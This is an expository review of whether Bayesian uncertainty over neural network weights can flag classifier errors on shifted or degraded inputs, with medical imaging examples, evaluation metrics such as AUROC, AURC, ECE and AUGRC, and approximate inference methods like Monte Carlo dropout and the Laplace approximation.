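# Whether Bayesian Uncertainty over Network Weights Can Flag a Classifier's Mistakes on Unfamiliar or Low-Quality Inputs

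## The question and the ideas it rests on

Bayesian deep learning is a family of methods that keep many plausible settings of a neural network's weights, where ordinary training keeps one. Each setting makes its own prediction, and the spread among the predictions measures uncertainty. Researchers hope to use this measure to flag likely mistakes by classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs such as scans, photographs or recordings into categories. Classifiers make the most mistakes on inputs that are noisy, damaged or unlike their training data. If the spread were high only on those inputs, a person could review them.

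A study of chest X-rays shows the kind of mistake an uncertainty estimate needs to flag. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, trained two standard image networks on 191,027 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and then ran them on X-rays from a different hospital system. One task was to spot pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung. On eight X-rays labeled as having no pneumothorax, one of the networks, a DenseNet-121, reported one with a probability of 0.9 or more. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction suggest a reason. They highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases where the network was confident and right, and in all eight false alarms. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the training patients, among whom catheters on the right side cause an unusual share of cases. The location was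 a useful clue in the training collection but a misleading one in the other hospital system, and the network's probability did not reflect the difference.

### What one network's probability leaves out

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as class probabilities:

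$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax confidence is the largest of the class probabilities. The softmax exponentiates the raw scores, so modest differences in score become large differences in probability. With two classes, a lead of 2.2 in raw score already gives the leading class 90%, and a lead of 3.9 gives it 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The softmax has no output for "none of these", so the probabilities of the ten digits had to add up to 100%.

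Even a well-behaved softmax leaves out uncertainty about the weights. Training finds one setting of the weights that fits the data and discards the rest, so the probabilities depend on the assumption that this setting is right. They can show that an image looks half like one class and half like another, but not that a different network, equally good on the training data, would have given a different answer.

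In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) ran a chest X-ray classifier 30 times on each image with dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's units on each pass, so that every pass behaves like a slightly different network. Confidence from a single ordinary pass detected the classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing. Adding the variation across passes raised the AUROC to 0.77. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero, and it comes from information that a single pass doesn't contain.

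### Bayes' rule over weights

Bayes' rule offers a way to keep the discarded networks. Write $w$ for all the weights together and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, a set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. A prior $p(w)$ assigns each setting a plausibility before any data arrive, and a bell curve around zero for every weight is a common choice. The data then reweight the settings:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(w)\,\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)}{\int p(w')\,\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w')\,dw'}$$

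The left-hand side is the posterior over the weights. The product in the numerator is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the observed labels. A setting of the weights ranks high if it fits the training data and was plausible under the prior. The integral in the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, but it runs over all possible weights, often in millions of dimensions, and nobody can compute it for a network of practical size. Every method in use therefore approximates the posterior.

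To classify a new input $x$, the Bayesian model average takes the prediction of every network and weights it by the posterior. In practice it averages over $S$ sampled networks:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

Suppose three sampled networks estimate the probability of pneumothorax on an X-ray as 0.98, 0.55 and 0.30. The average is 0.61, so the doctor sees a doubtful case, whereas the first network alone would have reported near-certainty.

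An ordinary point-estimate network fits the same formula with the entire posterior placed on one point, as Wilson (2020) points out in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*. That would do no harm if the data determined a single setting of the weights. But people routinely fit networks with millions of weights to thousands of examples, and Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that many different settings then perform well and would disagree on some test inputs. The average also assumes that one setting is correct, and it includes others only because the data are not enough to identify it. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one setting, and the average becomes a single network again.

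Networks with high posterior probability all fit the same labels, so they have to give similar answers near the training data. Further away, the labels constrain them less. Wilson argues that more functions remain consistent with the observations as one moves away from the data, so the uncertainty "should grow". Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) say more flatly in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* that the competing explanations will disagree on unfamiliar data and so lower the confidence. If errors also become more common away from the data, disagreement and error should rise together, and disagreement could serve as an alarm.

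Wilson and Izmailov checked the first half of this on a one-dimensional curve-fitting problem, small enough to compute the average almost exactly. The near-exact average showed high uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data points, where a cruder approximation showed far too little. This is less certain for an image classifier, because Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that networks with the same architecture and training images will disagree about a particular strange image. If every sampled network had learned to rely on the upper right lung, their average would have repeated the false alarms.

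### Two sources of uncertainty

The literature distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. The terms are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief, and dates their arrival in machine learning to the 2010s.

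Sleep research has examples of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained networks to label four-second windows of recordings from mice as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. Four of their test collections had labels from two people who worked independently and sometimes disagreed about a window. The uncertainty about those windows is aleatoric, because more recordings of the same kind would not settle which scorer was right. One of the four collections came from rats, but the networks had trained only on mice. Their uncertainty about rat sleep is epistemic, because training on labelled rat recordings would reduce it.

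Hauke and colleagues saw the same kind of reduction when they trained their X-ray classifier on ten nested subsets of the data, from about 138 images up to 137,593. More data lowered the variation across dropout passes at every stage of training, but the variation still rose late in training, once the classifier began to overfit.

The split is less clean than the examples make it look. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the features it receives. It is still useful here because it separates two possible uses of an uncertainty score, catching errors and catching unfamiliar inputs. If every sampled network gives two classes 50% each, the networks don't disagree at all, yet the classifier will be wrong about half the time on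 such inputs. A score for catching errors should be high in this case, but a score for catching unfamiliar inputs should not.

### Three kinds of unusual input

Inputs can be unusual because noise, blur, bad exposure or recording artifacts have damaged them. The damage may remove the information needed to determine the label, or make the input look like another class. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, found that brightening a photograph of a malignant skin lesion could make it resemble a benign one, with smoother and paler skin. Such an input may not look ambiguous to any network.

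Other inputs are of good quality and show familiar classes but come from a new source, such as another hospital, scanner, laboratory or population. The X-rays at the start of this section are an example. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of shift with a single public collection of gut endoscopy images. When they split the images at random into training and test sets, their classifier separated diseased from normal tissue with an AUROC of 0.994. When they trained on images of one native resolution and tested on all the others, the AUROC fell to 0.723. Resolution does not explain the whole drop. Only 837 images were left for training and validation, and resolution may be correlated with device or type of disease.

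Unfamiliar inputs also include new varieties of a known class. Bungert and colleagues trained a classifier only to label skin lesions as benign or malignant, and left certain subtypes out of the training data. They computed the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs for deferring. With ordinary softmax confidence as the score, this average was about 0.5% on familiar lesions and 49% on the held-out subtypes.

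Finally, an input may belong to a class that the classifier never saw in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane. Both possible answers are wrong, so the classifier should defer. They explain that its confidence may still be high because it learned only features that distinguish cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have some of them. Damaged images and images from new sources do have a right answer among the classes, and the classifier may well find it, so deferring on all of them could discard correct predictions.

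Real inputs often mix these kinds. The sleep collections of Sørensen and colleagues differed in both laboratory and signal type, and sometimes also in genotype or species.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel posed two problems: predicting whether a classifier will get a given input wrong, and predicting whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. Much later work addresses the second problem but presents the results as progress on the first. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers say they aim to detect errors, then score their methods on an "outlier label" that doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right.

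An example from pathology shows how detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting mistakes. In *Multiple-instance-learning-based detection of coeliac disease in histological whole-slide images*, a classifier got 32 of 34 biopsy slides right from a source it had not trained on. A perfect detector of unfamiliar sources would have flagged all 34, including the 32 the classifier got right. A scanning fault that blurred between a quarter and a half of the tissue caused the two errors.

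A classifier can also make mistakes on inputs that are not outliers. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks misclassified about 21% of its test images, which came from the same collection as its training images, so a perfect outlier detector would have caught none of those errors. Other inputs, such as patients' own photographs of their skin, fall between familiar images and outliers. Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Picking the Right Image to Classify* that an odd angle or different light does not make such a photograph an outlier, and that a detector would not flag it, although models often misclassify it.

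A method can get better at spotting unfamiliar inputs without getting better at spotting errors, even within one experiment. Sørensen and colleagues compared an ordinary network with MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks after smoothing the weights of each. On one of their two architectures, MultiSWA recognised unfamiliar recordings better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.75, but its error rate on those recordings, averaged over cut-offs, was 0.055, the same as the ordinary network's. On the other architecture both measures improved, and the averaged error rate roughly halved. So a gain at spotting unfamiliar inputs is some reason to expect a gain at spotting errors, but not a reliable one. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar conclusion for test images from the training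 source. Across six medical datasets, none of the advanced confidence scores they tried consistently beat plain softmax confidence at finding errors.

### Ranking, level and transfer

*UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, describes two ways a clinical model can fail, which are confident error and indiscriminate caution. An uncertainty score that never flags an input lets confident errors through, while flagging every input makes the model indiscriminately cautious. To avoid both failures, the score must meet three separate requirements.

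To flag mistakes, an uncertainty score should rank errors above correct answers. Jaeger and colleagues describe a rule in which the system gives the classifier's answer if confidence reaches a threshold and withholds it otherwise. If errors and correct answers have the same scores, no threshold helps. The quality of the ranking varies, and it can be poor where it would be most useful. Gröger and colleagues looked at patients with several photographs, some of which a model classified correctly and some not. Softmax confidence separated the correctly classified photographs from the others with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

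A score should also be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Someone deciding how much risk to accept needs this because ranking shows only which cases are worse, not how bad they are. A calibrated score can still rank cases poorly. For example, a classifier that is right on 80% of its inputs and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot single out an error. Adjusting the confidence also does not fix the classifier itself. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues adjusted their endoscopy classifier's confidence on images from the shifted set, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.172 to 0.036, but the classifier's ability to tell diseased tissue from normal did not recover.

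The last requirement is that a threshold set on clean, familiar data should still work once the data change. Good ranking on the new data does not ensure this. If blur lowers every image's uncertainty score by the same amount, errors still rank above correct answers, but many now fall below the old threshold. Hauke and colleagues report an encouraging but limited result for a thresholded score. They turned the uncertainty into a yes-or-no warning, with a cut-off tuned on validation X-rays, and passed it to an AI agent that decided whether to accept or escalate each finding. On the findings where the classifier was least stable, confident misdiagnoses fell from 8.5% when the agent received the raw numbers to 2.7% when it received the warning. However, the test X-rays came from the same cohort as the validation X-rays, so the result does not show whether the cut-off would work on different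 data.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a confidence correction on X-rays from the training collection, then applied it to images from a different hospital system. Their networks were slightly underconfident on the training collection's X-rays, so the correction sharpened the probabilities. On the new images, it raised average confidence in wrong answers for both networks and both conditions they tested, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764. A doctor who accepted every prediction with confidence above 0.9 would have let through at least as many errors after the correction, and probably more.

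## How to tell whether an uncertainty score is good enough

Ranking, calibration and whether a threshold still works when the data change each need a separate test. The classifier's accuracy also affects the common measures in different ways. This matters especially for Bayesian methods, because averaging several networks changes the answers as well as the uncertainty.

### Ranking

The AUROC for error detection is the share of wrong-right pairs in which the wrong answer has the lower confidence, with half a point for a tie. Let $g_i$ be the confidence in the answer to input $i$ (for an uncertainty score, flip the sign). With $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers,

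$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_w n_r}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{right}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[g_i < g_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[g_i = g_j]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A hospital would also want to know how many cases its staff must review and how many errors will slip through. The risk-coverage curve describes this trade-off. Suppose the system accepts every answer with confidence of at least $\tau$, and let $e_i$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

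$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}$$

A stricter threshold lowers the risk if the score is any good, but it always costs coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives this dependence as the reason for measures that cover the whole curve. The usual one is the area under it, AURC. To compute it, sort the inputs from most to least confident, find the error rate $R_k$ among the first $k$, and average:

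$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

In the table's example, a classifier's answers to five inputs, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The last column lists each confidence minus 0.30.

| Input | Answer | Coverage | Error rate so far | Confidence | Lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
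| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1/4 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The five error rates average to an AURC of about 0.197. Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Only one pair is in the wrong order, because input 3 is wrong but has higher confidence than input 4, which is right. The AUROC is therefore 5/6. If both errors had come last, the AUROC would have been 1 and the AURC 0.13. A random order would give an average AURC of 0.4, which is the classifier's error rate.

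### Level

The lowered confidences keep the order, so the AUROC is still 5/6 and the AURC still 0.197. They are much closer to the truth, though, since the classifier got only 60% of its answers right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, usually of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the average confidence there:

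$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

With ten bins, all five original confidences fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. They average 0.95, so the ECE is 0.35. The lowered confidences all fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 and average 0.65, so the ECE drops to 0.05.

Because of the absolute value, ECE doesn't show whether a classifier claims too much or too little. Overconfidence is arguably the worse fault when someone relies on the number, so Seligmann and colleagues drop the absolute value:

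$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

A negative signed calibration error means that the classifier is mostly overconfident, and a positive one means that it is mostly underconfident. The signed error equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Seligmann and colleagues found little cancellation in practice, because most of their models each erred in one direction on nearly all predictions. They still report both the signed and unsigned errors.

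Suppose a hospital's classifier accepts 1,000 scans with an average confidence of 0.95, which implies about 50 errors. The hospital then replaces its scanner, and 150 of the next 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, at the same average confidence. The error rate is now 15% instead of the implied 5%, so the signed ECE on the accepted scans is −0.10, but the AUROC might not have changed.

Ranking and level can also move in opposite directions. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and fitted two formulas that estimate the probability of an error. One used softmax confidence and entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. The other also used the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and the average representation of the predicted class. The formula with distance had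 a slightly better ECE, 0.019 against 0.026, but a worse AUROC for errors, 0.881 against 0.924. The 5,000 test images it rated least likely to be errors included 34 errors, compared with 8 for the other formula. The difference in ranking is much larger than the sampling noise in the test set, while the difference in ECE is too small to mean much. Both differences come from a single training run.

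Small differences in ECE generally deserve little weight, partly because errors within a bin can cancel out. For example, half of a bin's predictions might have confidence 0.92 and always be right, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 90% of the time. Accuracy and average confidence are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although each half is off by 8 percentage points. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that the result is biased and depends on the number of bins, and that no method can consistently estimate a squared version of the error without assumptions about the data. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes avoiding bins by training a second classifier to correct the predicted probabilities and measuring how large its corrections are.

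The log-likelihood and the Brier score need no bins. In their usual error form, where lower is better, they are

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \big(p_k(x_i) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = k]\big)^2 .$$

With two classes, a probability of 0.9 on the wrong one gives a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 2.3 and a Brier score of 1.62, where lower is better for both. A probability of 0.999 gives 6.9 and almost 2.0. The NLL grows without limit as the probability on the wrong class approaches 1, whereas the Brier score of a single prediction never exceeds 2. Both are proper scoring rules, so a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

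NLL and the Brier score each combine accuracy, ranking and level in one number, and Jaeger and colleagues object that this obscures whether errors stand out. Bayesian methods that average the predictions of several networks raise another problem. Because the logarithm is concave, the NLL of the averaged prediction can never be worse than the average NLL of the individual networks, and the same holds for the Brier score. Averaging alone can therefore improve on the typical network's score, so the improvement doesn't show that errors have become easier to flag.

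None of these level measures applies to mutual information, the usual score for how much the sampled networks disagree, because a mutual information of 0.08 does not imply an 8% error rate. Ordinary calibration applies to the averaged prediction, whose class probabilities can be compared directly with observed frequencies. Calibration of the epistemic uncertainty itself needs a different definition. A disagreement score can still flag errors, but someone has to use labelled data to set a threshold or fit a curve that turns the score into a probability. Jaeger and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to known right and wrong answers, and found that several scores other than softmax confidence then had competitive calibration.

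### Transfer

A team can set a useful threshold without calibrated scores. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, it can choose the threshold on validation data so that the system defers 20% of cases, or so that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. For the second goal, the validation error rate is too optimistic because it may be low by luck.

Gogulapati's procedure allows for chance in the calibration sample. For each candidate threshold, it counts the calibration images accepted and the errors among them, then computes an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. It keeps the threshold that accepts the most images among those whose limit is below the target. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 images and 15 of them were misclassified, an observed error rate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 4.0%. On the test set, it accepted 85%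 of images, with 2.05% errors. With only 250 calibration images, the limits were wider, so the procedure chose a stricter threshold, which accepted 71% of the test images. With so few calibration images, no threshold met the target for the formula that included distance.

This guarantee holds only if later images come from the same population as the calibration images. Jaeger and colleagues used a similar procedure on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and set a target error rate of 15%. The error rate stayed within the target on clean test images but began to exceed it when they corrupted the images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats sampling error and distribution shift as separate problems. It suggests more validation data and cautious confidence limits for sampling error. For distribution shift, it suggests detecting the shift statistically,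 reweighting the data or adapting the model.

A direct way to test whether a threshold transfers is to set it on the original data, apply it unchanged to the shifted data, and report both the new error rate and the new coverage. Coverage matters because a threshold can keep the error rate low by deferring almost every input. AUROC and AURC cannot replace this test because they summarize performance across all thresholds, and the team would need labels from the new source to find the right one. ECE on the shifted data comes closer because it would show that confidence no longer matches accuracy, but it does not test a particular threshold.

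### The effect of accuracy

AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score separates a classifier's errors from its correct predictions, whatever those errors are. This makes it awkward for comparing a Bayesian model average with a point-estimate network, because the two get different inputs wrong. If averaging corrects mainly the doubtful errors and leaves the confident ones, AUROC can fall even though the classifier makes fewer errors. Jaeger and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an uncertainty method makes the classifier less accurate by adding errors that are easy to detect, and AUROC rises.

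Jaeger and colleagues found that AUROC and AURC favored different methods when they compared dropout with ConfidNet, a module trained to predict the probability that a network gives to the true class. ConfidNet had the better AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging over dropout passes made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 dropout had the better AURC, 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073. They recommended AURC as the main measure because it accounts for both preventing and detecting errors.

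The drawback is that a good AURC may have little to do with the uncertainty score. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its score separates right from wrong perfectly. In the five-input example, a perfect score gives 0.13. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time gets about 0.05 with a score that is pure noise. The mass-spectra study therefore places each AURC on a scale between the perfect and the random value for the same classifier:

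$$\text{relAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

For the five inputs, this is $(0.197 - 0.13)/(0.4 - 0.13)$, or about 0.25, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance.

Rescaling does not remove another fault, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, find in AURC itself. Several of them, including Jaeger, had worked on the earlier paper that recommended it. An error in place $t$ of the confidence ranking raises the error rate at every later step, and its total contribution to AURC is

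$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}.$$

Errors among the most confident answers add far more to the AURC than later errors, because the system has accepted so few answers at that point. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, an error on the most confident answer adds about 14 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking. As a result, the AURC can improve while the classifier's accuracy and the ranking both get worse. Traub and colleagues show this with a toy set of 20 predictions and again on CIFAR-10, where one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than the entropy of averaged dropout predictions, but dropout had the better AURC. A few very confident errors among the other method's 446 were enough to cause this. The images behind these few errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may also amplify the effect of labelling mistakes.

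Their alternative divides by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. This generalized risk is the share of all inputs that end up as undetected errors:

$$\text{generalized risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \tau]$$

In the five-input example it is 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5 as coverage rises. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is 0.12. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle of a large test set. AUGRC also depends on accuracy and AUROC alone:

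$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

In the example, AUGRC is $\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.6\times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.4^2 = 0.04 + 0.08$. The second term, two thirds of the total, depends only on the classifier's error rate, so it would remain even with a perfect ranking. The formula also guarantees that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed.

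Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues tested. Once a threshold is set, though, selective risk is still the right measure, because a patient whose result the system has accepted wants to know the error rate among accepted results, not among all scans.

### Errors and outliers

The AUROC for out-of-distribution detection uses the same formula, but with outliers instead of errors as the positive cases. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 scans from its own hospital and on 80 of 100 scans from a new one. A score that only recognises the new hospital has a perfect out-of-distribution AUROC of 1. If the system defers every scan from the new hospital, it discards 80 correct answers and accepts all 10 errors from the familiar hospital. The score's AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.60.

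Jaeger and colleagues add that the protocol rewards high confidence in these familiar errors, because a familiar input counts as one to keep even when the classifier is wrong. They also found that researchers mostly tested confidence scores on data from the training source or on new classes, and seldom on the damaged images and new sources in between. Their own benchmark used one measure for all of these. Softmax confidence, from one network or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on every kind of test data except new classes. Methods built for out-of-distribution detection did best only when the new classes were very different from the training images.

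The benchmark also exposed a numerical fault that makes the softmax baseline look worse than it is. When a network's confidence is very close to 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so those predictions can no longer be ranked against each other. For a large image network on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of predictions. Recomputing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the network. A new uncertainty score could easily appear to beat softmax confidence because of this rounding.

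Jaeger and colleagues count inputs from new classes as errors, but they leave misclassified familiar inputs out of their new-class test so that it measures only the response to new classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) includes both, since a deployed classifier encounters both. It uses two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if the outlier score indicates that the input is familiar enough and the confidence score indicates that the answer is likely to be right. Accepted outliers and accepted wrong answers on familiar inputs both count as errors.

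From this they build two measures. DS-AURC (DS for "double scoring") averages the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage, counting coverage on familiar inputs only. DS-F1 uses the single pair of thresholds that best balances the share of accepted answers that are correct against the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and gets right. In one of their tests, the older measures gave conflicting results for two networks trained on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training gave the better AURC on familiar images, while training on images with pasted-in patches gave better detection of handwritten digits as outliers. Both DS measures favoured ordinary training.

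Li and colleagues then paired softmax confidence with each of several outlier scores. The table compares softmax confidence alone with the best pair. Lower values are better. "Similar" outliers have content close to that of the training images, and "distant" ones are images such as digits and textures.

| Training images | Outliers | AURC, softmax confidence alone | DS-AURC, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
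| CIFAR-100 | similar | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | distant | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet | similar | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet | distant | 0.098 | 0.077 |

Adding a second score cuts the area by 15% to 21% for distant outliers, but only by 3% to 6% for similar ones. Even these gains are generous. DS-AURC is computed with the best thresholds, chosen after the fact, so it can never be worse than the single-score version. Each row of the table also uses whichever second score works best with softmax confidence. The values depend on how many outliers the test set contains, and a hospital doesn't know in advance how many it will see.

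Improving the network itself helped more with similar outliers. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, combines stronger image distortions during training with an optimiser that seeks stable solutions and a running average of the weights. With softmax confidence as the only score, it lowered the DS-AURC for similar outliers on CIFAR-100 from 0.202 to 0.173. Accuracy also rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of this gain comes from making fewer errors rather than flagging them better.

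Li and colleagues also tested whether thresholds transfer to a different kind of outlier. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with outliers from CIFAR-10, then applied them to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. Using softmax confidence and the outlier score together gave an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, against 24.4 for softmax confidence alone and 24.9 for the outlier score alone. Thresholds tuned on the test data would have given the pair 31.9, so the poorly placed thresholds lowered F1 by almost six points, while adding a second score raised it by only one or two. The softmax threshold chosen on the validation data accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.927, but the best cut-off on the test data was 0.371.

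## Methods that turn one training set into many plausible networks

A disagreement score requires several networks that all fit the training data. Since the exact posterior is infeasible to compute, most methods draw these networks from a simpler distribution $q(w)$. The methods differ in how they find $q$, how much they store, and how much of the posterior $q$ covers.

Most of them build on ordinary training, which minimises the loss

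$$L(w) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \log p(w).$$

This is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. The first term penalises a poor fit to the labels. With a bell-curve (Gaussian) prior, the second term penalises large weights, which is known as weight decay. A point-estimate network therefore sits near a local peak of the posterior, at the bottom of a valley, or basin, in the loss. A large network has many basins, and training from different random starts usually ends in different ones.

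### Random versions of one network

Dropout normally runs only during training, where it guards against overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on for predictions, as Hauke and colleagues did with their X-rays, and averages the results of $S$ passes. Training stays the same, and there is only one set of weights to store. For CIFAR-10, Seligmann and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 and 50 passes per image. Critics object that the result is not a true posterior, because the dropout rate is usually set by hand and doesn't change with the amount of data. The weights can still adapt to the noise, though, and the predictions of Hauke and colleagues' classifier did vary less as its training set grew.

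Variational inference chooses a family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. It measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The posterior is unknown, but maximising the following quantity, the evidence lower bound, leads to the same $q$:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\Big[\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\Big] - \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

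The first term rewards $q$ when networks drawn from it fit the labels, and the second penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own independent Gaussian. Each training step draws a network by setting each weight to $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is fresh random noise, and then adjusts the means $\mu_j$ and spreads $\sigma_j$ by gradient descent. To make a prediction, the method draws $S$ networks in the same way and averages their outputs.

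The independence assumption prevents $q$ from representing correlations between weights. If two weights can rise and fall together without changing the network's output, the posterior is wide in that direction, but independent Gaussians cannot match this shape and have to be narrow for both weights. The KL divergence also heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, which tends to confine a single Gaussian to one basin.

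IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) keeps the independent Gaussians but fits them with natural gradients. Unlike ordinary gradient descent, these take into account that a small change in a mean matters much more when the spread is narrow than when it is wide. IVON also estimates how steeply the loss curves for each weight and derives the spread from that, so a weight gets a narrow Gaussian if a small change to it would sharply raise the loss. Because it doesn't train the spreads separately, it has half as many trainable parameters as standard mean-field inference.

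The Laplace approximation starts after training has finished. It measures the curvature of the loss at the trained weights $\hat w$ and fits a Gaussian there:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\big(\hat w,\; H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = \nabla^2 L(w)\,\big|_{w=\hat w}$$

The matrix $H$ has one entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion for a network with a million weights. The usual remedy is to apply the formula to only the last layer and freeze the rest. A last layer that connects 64 features to ten classes has 650 weights, including biases, so its matrix has 422,500 entries. Fitting takes a single pass through the training data. To make a prediction, the method runs the input through the frozen layers once and then through many sampled last layers. All the sampled networks therefore share the same internal representation of the image.

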